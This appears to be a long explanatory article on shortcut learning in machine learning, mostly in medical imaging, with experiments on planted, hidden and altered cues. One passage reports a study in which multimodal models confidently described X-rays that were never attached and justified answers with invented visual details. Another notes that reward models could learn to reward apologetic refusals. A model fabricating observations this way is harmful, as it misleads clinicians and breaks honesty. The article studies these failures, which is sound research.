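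These results come from a small dataset, and the two devices were slightly different versions of the same model, so identical devices might be harder to tell apart. Bender and colleagues also created the correlations themselves by choosing which patients to include. The experiment therefore shows what a machine learning model would do with such a correlation, but not how often one arises in clinics.

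Encouragingly, the model trained without a correlation between device and disease treated both devices alike. The device was just as recognisable in its images, but recognising it did not help to predict the disease. Balancing the data may therefore be more practical than trying to remove every trace of the machine. But researchers have to leave patients out to do this, and it works only for cues they know about. Bender and colleagues point out that a single machine also changes as its sensors age. If a clinic scans its healthy volunteers first and its patients a year later, the state of the sensors will correlate with the disease even though all the scans came from the same device.

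### Reading a drop, or the lack of one

A lower score at a new hospital means that the old score doesn't apply there, but the cause may not be a shortcut. The new hospital may define the disease differently or see milder cases, or the old score may have been inflated by pooling, as the 0.931 was. Zech and colleagues note that a model tested on noisy labels at its original hospital might even score higher elsewhere on a clean set of clear-cut cases. To attribute a drop to a shortcut, researchers need further evidence, such as results from the artificial datasets or from the checks that DeGrave and colleagues made on their labels.

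A model that scores equally well at other hospitals may still be relying on a shortcut, because some cues, like asthma, probably work almost everywhere. Hospitals generally use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department, so a model that treated a portable X-ray as a sign of pneumonia might keep its AUC at almost any hospital. A model for collapsed lungs could do the same by detecting the chest drains used to treat them. Neither model would help a doctor much, since doctors already know which patients are bedridden or have a tube in their chest. At every hospital, the pneumonia model would give low scores to patients who walk in with early pneumonia.

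A team that suspects a model is using the portable scanner as a cue could test it at a hospital that X-rays all its patients with portable machines, where the type of scanner would not help predict pneumonia. If there is no such hospital, the team can test the model on portable X-rays alone and measure how well it separates patients with pneumonia from those without it.

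## Breaking test results down by patient group

Testing a pneumonia model on portable X-rays alone is a simple form of subgroup analysis, in which researchers score a model separately on different groups of patients. Subgroup analysis doesn't require data from a second hospital, and it can reveal a shortcut that works at every hospital if researchers compare the right groups.

### Four groups

Suppose a hospital tests a model that detects collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on 1,000 X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out, and then X-ray the patient again, so most of the positive images show a drain. The table gives invented results for a model that relies mainly on the drain.

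| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| No collapse, drain | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| No collapse, no drain | 880 | 861 | 98% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

*Worst-group accuracy* is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, which here is 25%. Overall accuracy is still 95% because each group counts in proportion to its size. Images of collapsed lungs without a drain make up only 2% of the total, so the model could miss all of them and still score 94.5%.

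The team has to split the results by both disease and drain to see the problem. Splitting by disease alone would not reveal it, since the model is right on 81% of the collapsed lungs and 97% of the other images. Splitting by drain alone would be worse, because the model scores 84% on images with a drain and 96% on those without. It would therefore seem more reliable on the images without a drain, where it misses three-quarters of the collapsed lungs.

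Small groups give noisy results. If a model is correct for 5 of 20 patients, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 9% to 49%. The worst of many groups will also look bad by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of 20 groups of 20 patients, at least one group will score 75% or less more often than not.

### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found much the same pattern in a real model. They took a model that Zech had built to reproduce CheXNet and tested it on the NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The team then labelled the test images for drains and found that 80% of the collapsed lungs had one.

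The model's AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall score therefore came mostly from the patients who needed the model least, because patients with a drain are already being treated and are usually out of danger, whereas an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

The three AUCs are slightly inconsistent. If the researchers had compared both kinds of case with the same negative images, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the other two, about 0.91. They may have used slightly different labels for the overall figure. The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is too wide for this inconsistency to matter much.

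The gap could also arise because doctors tend to leave small collapses undrained, and small collapses are harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides further evidence that drains themselves matter. Earlier studies had found that models detected collapsed lungs better in one sex than in the other, and drains were not equally common in men and women. In the CheXpert dataset, the difference in performance between the sexes was significant with the natural mix of drains (p < 0.001) but not when the researchers balanced the presence of drains (p > 0.1). This suggests that much of the apparent sex bias came from the drain shortcut, although a non-significant gap may not be zero.

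Other weak subgroups in the Oakden-Rayner study were not caused by shortcuts. A hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones, which are harder to see. Another model, which sorted X-rays of bones and joints into normal and abnormal, had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for joints with degenerative disease. Wrong labels probably contributed, since only 60% of the degenerative cases were labeled abnormal. When a team finds a low subgroup score, it still has to find out whether a shortcut, wrong labels or harder cases are responsible.

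### Groups that nobody recorded

The NIH dataset had no column for chest drains, so a routine breakdown by age and sex would have missed them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups:

- Experts can list the important subgroups in advance and label the test images accordingly. This catches only the groups they think of.
- An expert can look through the model's mistakes for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the drains. A rare but dangerous group may not stand out.
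- A program can sort the test images into clusters, using the numbers the network computes internally, and compare their error rates.

The researchers tried the third method with a simple clustering program. A drain appeared in 17% of the collapsed-lung images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, so a person comparing the clusters would probably have noticed the difference. The method failed on the bone X-rays, where degenerative disease made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other.

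*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises a general objection to clustering: training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation, such as how a technician took the picture, so its internal representations may not contain the differences researchers hope to find. This is a serious problem if poor image quality causes the errors, but it matters less for shortcuts, because a network that relies on chest drains must represent them somewhere.

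### Predicting one biomarker through another

A misleading cue can also be part of the disease, rather than a result of treatment like a chest drain. A biomarker is a molecular feature of a tumour, such as a mutation in the BRAF gene, that helps doctors choose a treatment. Finding one normally takes a molecular test, but researchers have trained models to predict biomarkers from microscope images of the tumour, which would be faster and cheaper.

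In 2026, a team led from Warwick published a study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* that tested leading AI methods for predicting cancer biomarkers on more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, the models' high scores often came from features that accompany the biomarker. For example, BRAF mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in repeated stretches of DNA, so a model can learn to recognise MSI and use it to predict BRAF mutations.

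Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 tumours have MSI, and that a BRAF mutation is present in 100 of those 200 and in 40 of the other 800. A model that detects MSI perfectly and predicts a BRAF mutation whenever it finds MSI will be right about 860 tumours (86%), with an AUC of 0.80. Within each group, however, it makes the same prediction for every tumour, so its AUC is 0.5. Its accuracy among tumours without MSI is still 95%, even though it misses all 40 mutations, because mutations are rare in that group.

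The Warwick team tested real models this way, within groups such as tumours with MSI or high-grade breast cancers. Accuracy "fell substantially", though the university's account gives no figure. Even a good model can be expected to lose some accuracy. If it combines MSI with direct signs of the mutation, testing it only on tumours with MSI removes one of its sources of information. The important measure is how far the model's AUC within the group stays above 0.5.

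The researchers also compared the models with tumour grade, pathologists' rating of how abnormal the cells look. On certain tasks, the models scored just over 80% and grade alone scored about 75%. This comparison is useful because it measures what the models add to information the hospital already has. But the university calls both figures "accuracy scores" without saying whether they are AUCs or shares of correct answers. If they are shares, and three-quarters of the tumours lacked the biomarker, a model that always answered "absent" would also score 75%.

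Because the link between BRAF and MSI is biological, a model that relies on it could pass external validation. The model would still be wrong about patients whose tumours have one feature without the other, and a laboratory that had already tested for MSI would learn nothing from its predictions.

### Do the best models stay the best elsewhere?

Developers who choose a model by its score on familiar data assume that it will also beat its rivals on data from elsewhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that this is usually true. They trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data. Accuracy often dropped on the new data, but on most datasets the points lay close to a rising line after they rescaled the axes. The pattern held for satellite photographs even when they scored each model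 by its accuracy in the region of the world where it did worst.

Slides of breast cancer tissue were an exception. Models that were about 95% accurate at the hospitals they were trained on scored from 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% at a new hospital.

Researchers have often taken the general pattern as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare, since models that improved by exploiting them should do worse elsewhere. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) disputes this. The MIT team trained 1,800 models to distinguish chest X-rays with an abnormal finding from those without one. The training images came from four public collections, and the outside test used 71,433 images from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR, collected at a single institution.

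Across the models, the correlation between accuracy at home and accuracy on all the outside images was 0.85. The researchers then found a subset of 55,000 outside images, 77% of the total, on which models that did better at home tended to do worse. The correlation on this subset was −0.46 in their main results, though one of their graphs gives −0.60.

MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes the result more dramatically, saying that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. But the home data came from several hospital systems, and the 75% figure refers to images, not patients. A correlation of −0.46 is only a tendency and doesn't mean the ranking of models was reversed.

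### Searching for a bad subset

The method, called OODSelect, starts from a table of which models classified which outside images correctly. It then looks for the set of S images that makes this correlation as low as possible:

minimise corr(a, b(s)), with S images selected

Here *a* lists the models' accuracies on in-distribution data, *b(s)* lists their accuracies on the selected images, and *s* marks which images are selected. Both sets of accuracies are rescaled the way Miller and colleagues did it. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the program gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights. The researchers repeated the search for different subset sizes *S*. The correlation was −0.99 for 10,000 images, −0.83 for 50,000 and about zero for 60,000. The "75%" is roughly the largest share of images for which the correlation stayed at or below −0.3.

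A search like this could find a bad subset by luck, just as the worst of 20 groups can look bad by luck. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to choose the images, another 20% to tune the search, and the last 20% to calculate the correlations they report. The correlation was 0.84 in random subsets of 55,000 images. The negative correlation was weaker but still present when the search and the final test used models with different designs. It therefore reflects something about these images that carries over to new models.

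The researchers did not test whether the result carries over to new patients. The search lists images without describing what kind of patient belongs on the list, so a hospital cannot tell whether its next patient does. In the subset, 68% of patients had one category of pleural disease, which affects the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% in the full collection. The two groups also differed in sex, race and visible medical devices. These differences are too small to identify the patients at risk.

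The search also makes the 75% figure seem worse than it is. Once the program has found a core of images on which better models do worse, it can add images on which all the models do about equally well, and the correlation will stay negative for a while. The correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost. Suppose the models are ranked by their accuracy on data from the training distribution. From the weakest model to the strongest, accuracy falls from 78% to 76% on the 55,000 selected images and rises from 50% to 80% on the remaining 16,433. The strongest model is then only two percentage points less accurate than the weakest on 77% of the images, and its overall accuracy is 77%, compared with 72% for the weakest.

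It is also uncertain whether spurious correlations caused the reversal. Mislabelled images could have contributed, because better models more often give the correct answer on them, which the test counts as wrong. If this were the main cause, better general-purpose vision-language models should also have done worse on the selected X-rays. But among those the researchers tested, which they had not trained on the home collections, higher accuracy at home went with higher accuracy on the selected X-rays (a correlation of 0.94). Differences in labelling rules are harder to rule out. The five collections followed different guidelines, so a model that had learned the home rules well would be marked wrong wherever the outside rules differed.

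The two studies are compatible, because home accuracy can be a good guide to which model will do best on average at a new hospital but a poor guide to which will do best for a particular group there. Salaudeen and colleagues say only that the rising line "can be" an artefact of averaging in the conference proceedings version of their paper, but they say it "often" is in the version posted in October 2025.

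### Race, sex and age in medical images

Hospitals record age, sex and race more often than other patient groups, and a model may be able to recognise these from medical images alone. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On images from other sources, the AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for chest X-rays and 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans. For mammograms it was 0.81. Radiologists generally consider the task close to impossible. The researchers also cite earlier models that predicted sex and age from chest X-rays or retinal photographs.

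Gichoya and colleagues could not find out what the networks were using to predict race. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of only 0.55, and a model given age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. Hiding the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, made little difference. In most cases, one-ninth of an X-ray worked almost as well as the whole. The networks also did well when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine, so differences in equipment cannot explain the result. One smaller study, with 1,296 X-rays, reported an AUC of only 0.66, which Gichoya and colleagues suggest may be due to how its model was trained.

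However, these networks were trained to recognise race. A model trained to find pneumonia might not use race, just as the disease model in the photoacoustic experiments did not use information about the device when it did not help.

A diagnostic model that uses a patient's age may or may not be taking a shortcut, depending on what it is meant to estimate. Many diseases are more common in older people, so age is relevant to how likely a patient is to be ill. It is much less relevant to what an image shows, and a doctor who wants to know only what the image shows can be misled by an estimate of how likely the patient is to be ill. For example, if a patient's age multiplies the odds of a disease by 4 and a shadow on the lung multiplies them by 3, a starting risk of 1% rises to about 11%. If the model has already counted age and the doctor then adjusts for it again, the estimate rises to about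 33%.

Using age can also be a mistake. In an example from MIT, a model trained on many older patients with pneumonia but few younger ones might predict the disease only in older people. If the lack of younger patients came from how the hospital collected its images, the model has learned a spurious correlation.

Race is harder to justify as a cue. Gichoya and colleagues define it as a social and political category, distinct from genetic ancestry. It can predict disease, and they cite evidence that heart disease is more common among Black patients in their setting. But this link may depend on living conditions and access to care, which vary between places and change over time. The labels can also be biased, as in the stroke records, if doctors have missed a disease more often in one group. Gichoya and colleagues cite a study in which chest X-ray models wrongly classified Black and female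 patients as healthy more often than white and male patients.

Such gaps need careful comparison before anyone attributes them to the model's use of race or sex. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that groups may differ in which diseases they have, and some diseases are harder to detect. It therefore tests every demographic group on the same mix of findings and labels. This would remove a gap caused by one group having more of the difficult diagnoses, but would not by itself remove one caused by chest drains, because two groups can have the same number of collapsed lungs and different numbers of drains.

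## Experiments with planted, removed and altered cues

A gap between two patient groups' scores rarely proves what a model relies on. Experiments give stronger evidence, because researchers change the cue themselves and keep everything else the same, as Pfungst did when he hid the questioner from Hans. They use three designs:

- They can plant a cue in the training data so that it goes with the answer, then test the model where the cue is missing or misleading. If it makes more mistakes than a model trained without the cue, the planted correlation caused them. This shows what such a model can learn from such data, but not what any model in use has learned. The artificial hospital datasets that Zech and colleagues built work this way.
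- They can hide the part of the input that should contain the answer. If a model still does well, it can get information from somewhere else, although the test doesn't show what that information is.
- They can alter one detail of an input and compare the model's answers before and after. If the answer changes, this particular model depends on that detail, provided the edit changed nothing else.

### Birds on the wrong background

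The best-known planted cue is the background in Waterbirds, a dataset introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Its makers cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto landscapes from another. *Just Train Twice* (2021) explains that seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo or broadleaf forests.

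In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. There are 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the test set, half of each kind appears on each background. The test set has about 3.5 times as many landbirds as waterbirds, according to the counts in *SwordBench* (2026), so a model that always answered "landbird" would score 78%.

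In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), a model given standard training on the full set of these pictures scored 93.6% overall and 74.9% on its worst group. When trained only on birds with matching backgrounds, it scored 68.4% overall, worse than always answering "landbird", and 33.4% on its worst group. If this second model got every matching test picture right, it got only about 37% of the mismatched ones right. The two training sets differed by 240 pictures, 5% of the total, so a few counterexamples can make a large difference.

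The strength of the cue also matters. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to some of the dog pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. As the share of dog pictures with the patch rose, the network got worse at recognising dogs without the patch and ships with it.

A model choosing among ten classes can be wrong without having followed the cue. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) therefore uses pictures in which the object indicates one class and the texture another, and counts separately how often the model's answer matches each.

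A network's design also affects how much it relies on planted cues. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) planted cues based on position and brightness. Convolutional networks were somewhat resistant to these cues when training adjusted the weights in small steps. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, made almost no use of the real content, especially without information about each patch's position.

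### Five pairs of sounds

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) compared five cues in real recordings. They trained classifiers to recognise applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. For each sound, they built one training set in which every clip of that sound also contained an accompanying sound, such as laughter with applause, and another in which none did. The clips of the other four sounds were the same in both sets and never contained the accompanying sound.

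The table gives the average of the share of target clips that the model recognised and the share of other clips that it correctly rejected. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Target and accompanying sound | Trained with it, tested with it | Trained with it, tested without it | Trained without it, tested with it | Trained without it, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.801 | 0.899 |
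| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.856 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.762 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.807 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 | 0.829 |

The researchers count a shortcut as learned if the model trained with the accompanying sound did significantly worse when tested without it. Four of the five cues, all except the clock, met this criterion. The effect was largest for liquids. The other test clips did not change, so the drop of 0.268 means the model recognised about 54 percentage points fewer liquid clips when they had no speech over them.

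The last two columns show results for models trained without the cue. For cars and liquids, these models did about equally well on both sets of clips, so the two sets were about equally hard. The bird model trained without wind still did better on the windy clips, so those were probably easier, and the shortcut may explain only about half of the drop for birds. For applause, the clips with laughter were harder, so the drop understates the shortcut's effect. Each comparison involves only about 50 target clips, so all these estimates are rough.

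### Where in a network the shortcut sits

If a shortcut were confined to one layer of a network, developers could retrain only that layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested whether shortcuts are localized in this way by combining parts of networks trained on clean data with parts trained on data containing a planted cue.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network trained on clean pictures gets 10% of a clean test wrong and one trained on pictures with the cue gets 40% wrong. Each network has an early part, which extracts features from the picture, and a late part, which turns them into an answer. The researchers can make two swaps:

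- They keep the early part from the network trained with the cue and train a new late part on clean pictures. If 25% of the answers are still wrong, 15 of the 30 extra points remain because the early part no longer passes on enough about the bird itself. Tsoy and Konstantinov call this forgetting core features.
- They keep the clean early part and train a new late part on pictures with the cue. If 30% of the answers are wrong instead of 40%, the other early part had added 10 points by making the background easy to use. They call this encoding spurious features.

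The real experiments divided each of four types of network into six blocks and trained the mixed and original networks side by side. They used Waterbirds, CIFAR-10 pictures with a digit printed in the corner, and photographs of faces in which gender correlated with hair colour. No single block accounted for the whole shortcut. The early layers mostly encoded the cue, and the later layers mostly lost the core features. The dataset and the type of network together explained 87% of the variation in where the encoding happened, so a remedy aimed at one layer may not transfer to another model.

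### Hiding the lungs

When a model is trained on ordinary hospital data, nobody knows in advance which cue to look for, but doctors know where the evidence should be. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained models on five versions of 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection. One version was the full image. Two had the lungs blacked out, either along their outline or with a rectangle, and two showed only the lungs, cut out in the same two ways.

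Models trained and tested with the rectangle over the lungs still did well, and their lowest AUC across the five conditions was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray had an AUC of 0.60 for pneumonia, so the image outside the rectangle contained predictive information beyond those three facts.

This result shows that the area outside the lungs contains usable information, but not that an ordinary model uses it. The researchers therefore also tested the models trained on full images. For all five conditions, these models did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. When the images showed only the lungs, cut out along their outline, the AUC for some conditions, including pneumonia, was near or below 0.5.

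Not all of this is shortcut learning. Fluid in the chest collects around the lungs, and an enlarged heart lies between them, so doctors also look outside the lungs for these conditions. Blacking out the lungs along their outline leaves their shape visible. An image that shows only the lungs on a black background is unlike anything the model saw in training, which could lower its score whatever cue it normally uses. Scores recovered considerably when the visible area was a rectangle that included some of the surroundings. The most convincing evidence of shortcut learning is the pneumonia result with the lungs hidden behind a rectangle, because pneumonia is a disease of the lungs.

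The same test can also give a reassuring result. Sourget and colleagues trained other models to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors diagnose it from the optic disc, where the nerve enters the eye. Models that were never shown the disc had an AUC of 0.58 or 0.44, depending on how it was hidden, while a model shown only the disc had an AUC of 0.78.

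### Beer drinkers' knees

Researchers can also train a model to predict something that the image should not show. A team led from Dartmouth Health, a hospital group in New Hampshire, trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that the team used more than 25,000 X-rays. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The predictions were therefore far from reliable but clearly better than guessing.

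Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* attributes these predictions to confounding factors such as the X-ray equipment and the clinic. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that a network could identify the clinical centre from a knee X-ray with over 95% accuracy. Networks could also learn to predict the year the X-ray was taken. When the team tried to remove one such cue, the network learned another that it had not previously used.

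Dartmouth Health says the predictions have no medical basis, but the cue may still be a real characteristic of the patient. Suppose the network can infer a person's sex from a knee X-ray. If 60% of men and 30% of women drink beer (invented figures), sex alone gives an AUC of about 0.65. The network would then be using sex to predict who drinks beer, rather than detecting an effect of beer on knees. A researcher looking for new signs of disease in X-rays could easily mistake this kind of correlation for a physical effect.

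### Questions about missing images

Researchers can test language models that accept images by removing the image altogether. In *Mirage*, a Stanford preprint from March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues asked such models questions like "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching an image. They tested 12 models, according to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate*.

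On a set of 200 such questions, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. When given a common instruction to base answers on the visual evidence, most models confidently described the missing image 90% to 100% of the time. These figures come from the programming interfaces that developers use. In the ordinary chat applications, the models noticed the missing image more often.

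The team then tested four of the models on six standard benchmarks without the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. The preprint gives enough detail to compare scores directly for three models and three benchmarks. The last column covers only questions that none of the three models had answered correctly without the image.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | With images, remaining questions |
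|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76% | 48% | 67% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68% | 50% | 68% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 81% | 45% | 73% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 66% | 44% | 41% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 66% | 49% | 39% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 62% | 44% | 15% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 64% | 45% | 22% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 69% | 32% | 23% |

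On the two medical and biological benchmarks, Gemini-3-Pro's gain from images was larger than its accuracy without them. On MicroVQA, for example, it scored 32% without images and gained 37 points with them. These figures contradict Asadi and colleagues' statement that accuracy without images was higher than the gain from images in every case.

The 70% to 80% also includes lucky guesses. A model that gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right with the image would get 50% right by guessing, which is 71% of its original score. Guessing also affects the last column. Removing every question that any of the three models got right eliminated 77% of MicroVQA, but three models guessing at random among five options would eliminate 49%. The remaining questions probably include many whose wording points to a wrong answer, so the low scores there understate the models' ability to interpret images.

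Still, luck doesn't explain scores of 44% to 49% on questions with five options. Some of these questions describe a patient's symptoms, and a good doctor could often answer from the description alone. Others have wording that gives the answer away, or may have appeared in the models' training data, since the benchmarks are public. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy, which suggests that its training data included material related to the benchmark.

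Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A top score on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model can read an X-ray.

To screen out questions that a model can answer without the image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. This may catch too few of them, because GPT-5.1 scored lower when told to guess than when it answered as though it had the image. The researchers suggest that the model works differently in the two cases. But the guessing prompt also asked it to write a reason, which could have changed the score.

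The models in the table still scored higher with the images than without them, by 17 to 40 percentage points. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found a wider range across ten subject areas, from 1 to 77 points. A benchmark score is easier to interpret next to the same model's score without the images.

### Adding a disease to an X-ray

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) altered one finding at a time to show which detail a model depends on, which removing a whole image can't do. Their program takes a real chest X-ray and a written request, such as "add fluid around the lung", and produces an edited X-ray of the same person. Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For six of the eight findings tested, the requested disease appeared in 89% to 99% of the images. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, for which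 the figures were 76% and 70%.

The researchers then used RoentMod to add diseases to X-rays without any findings, and tested existing models that detect many diseases at once on the edited images. In every model, adding one disease changed the predictions for the others. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predicted chance of a hernia. The researchers measured each change by how many percentile points the image moved up the model's ranking. In Ark+, the model with the weakest signs of shortcut learning, adding a lung mass still moved images up by 20 to 58 points for the other diseases. In ElixrB, images moved up by 58 to 75 points for predictions of pneumonia or fluid in the lungs.

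However, the edits often changed more than one thing. An enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for most other requests, and in 92% of those that asked for fluid in the lungs. A model that reported an enlarged heart in these images may have been right. The image generator had learned from hospital X-rays, so it probably reproduced findings that occur together in real patients. The hernia result is harder to explain this way, because fluid in the lungs and a hernia have no obvious medical connection.

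Cooke and colleagues also trained a model on edited images to weaken these links. The model then tended to miss a second disease when one was already present, because each edit had added only one disease.

### Changing words but keeping the meaning

Text is easier to edit precisely. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) studied models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In MNLI, the standard training set for this task, the word "never" is correlated with the contradiction label, probably because people who wrote contradictory sentences often just negated the original. A model could use that word to predict contradiction without comparing the sentences.

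In UNMASK, a language model proposes suspicious patterns and writes each one as a small program that checks whether a text contains it. UNMASK keeps only the patterns that statistical tests link to a particular answer, and repeats the tests on a separate part of the data. A second language model then rewrites sentences to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and a third checks the result. The researchers measure whether removing the pattern lowers the probability that the classifier gives to the answer linked to it. Human reviewers checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct answer.

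Ten patterns reached the last step, including shared words between the two sentences and negation in the second. The edits confirmed that BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of them and RoBERTa, a later version with more training, relied on six. One pattern multiplied the odds of contradiction by about ten in the training data, but neither model relied on it.

As a control, the researchers applied the method to film reviews, where the model should use words such as "awful". None of the 13 patterns they tested had a significant effect. They wanted this result, but it has a simpler explanation. An editor who must remove "awful" and keep the review negative will probably write "terrible", and a model that reacts to negative words will give the same answer.

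The method also cannot easily separate patterns that occur together, because the edits usually remove them all at once. The measured effect of each pattern is therefore an upper limit on that pattern's own effect.

### Do current language models still take shortcuts?

UNMASK offers little direct evidence about the chatbots of 2026, because BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019. But it gives some reason to expect that better training removes certain shortcuts. On HANS, a test in which word overlap between two sentences is a misleading cue, BERT scored about 52%, close to guessing, and RoBERTa scored 74%. RoBERTa did not improve on BERT in a test of detecting toxic online comments, where mentions of religion, race or gender can act as a cue. On the group of comments each model handled worst, RoBERTa scored 56% and BERT 59%.

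Models that accept images sometimes describe missing images or answer questions correctly without them, at least on benchmarks. The Stanford team tested leading models from 2025, and in some families the newer versions described missing images more often than the older ones. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, from October 2026, found that at least one of five models could answer 46% of its questions correctly without the image, though some of those answers must have been lucky guesses.

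The evidence from text alone is more mixed. The paired-résumé audits showed that changing a name can still shift recent models' answers, usually by a few percentage points or less. Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench2, a collection of human preferences for testing reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. They found that an apologetic refusal perfectly predicted the preferred answer in the safety questions. A reward model could learn to reward apologies, but the researchers did not test whether any had.

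### What heat maps leave out

Researchers can use heat maps to look for shortcuts without designing a new experiment. One common method, SHAP, divides a picture into patches, covers different combinations of them, and calculates how much each patch contributed to the model's answer. The map indicates which patches mattered, but not which of their properties the model used.

Sourget and colleagues altered the images for the glaucoma model that saw only the optic disc. They slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images and left the healthy images alone. The model's AUC rose from 0.78 to 1, although the size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma. Doctors compare the disc with the cup, a hollow at its centre. A heat map of this model would highlight the disc, since the rest of the image was black. A doctor would see the right place highlighted and could not tell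 that the model was responding to the disc's size.

A cue that is spread over the whole picture, like the sensor noise in the photoacoustic scans, would also be hard to spot on a map, because no region would stand out. Maps work better when the cue is confined to one part of the input. Bolaños and colleagues extracted the moments that most influenced their sound classifiers and had other models describe them. The descriptions correctly included laughter or speech for three of the four learned shortcuts, but for the wind, which can last a whole clip, they included only a "continuous sound".

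Written explanations need at least as much caution. Without an image, the models in the Stanford study still justified their answers with visual details, and Asadi and colleagues could see no difference between these explanations and the ones the models gave for real images.

### Are planted cues too easy?

The main objection to planted cues is that they are cleaner and stronger than any cue a model would meet in practice. In Waterbirds, the correlation between bird and background is about 0.87, compared with 0.49 between hospital and pneumonia in the pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. The corner digits in Tsoy and Konstantinov's pictures matched the class in at least 15 of every 16 images. A model that learns such a cue might ignore a fainter or less reliable one.

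Researchers can address this objection by weakening the cue. In the photoacoustic experiments, even a correlation of 0.25 produced a bias. They can also use natural cues, as Bolaños and colleagues did with sounds that occur together in real recordings. Their design addresses only half of the objection, because the accompanying sound was in every target clip and no others, which would rarely happen in an ordinary collection.

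Tests that hide or alter parts of the input answer the objection better, because they also find shortcuts in models trained on data that nobody manipulated, such as PadChest and MNLI. The results also support part of the objection, since neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on a strong natural cue.

Planted cues may also make shortcuts look easier to fix than they are. Waterbirds has one main cue, which researchers know in advance. The knee X-rays had several, and when the researchers suppressed one, the network used another.

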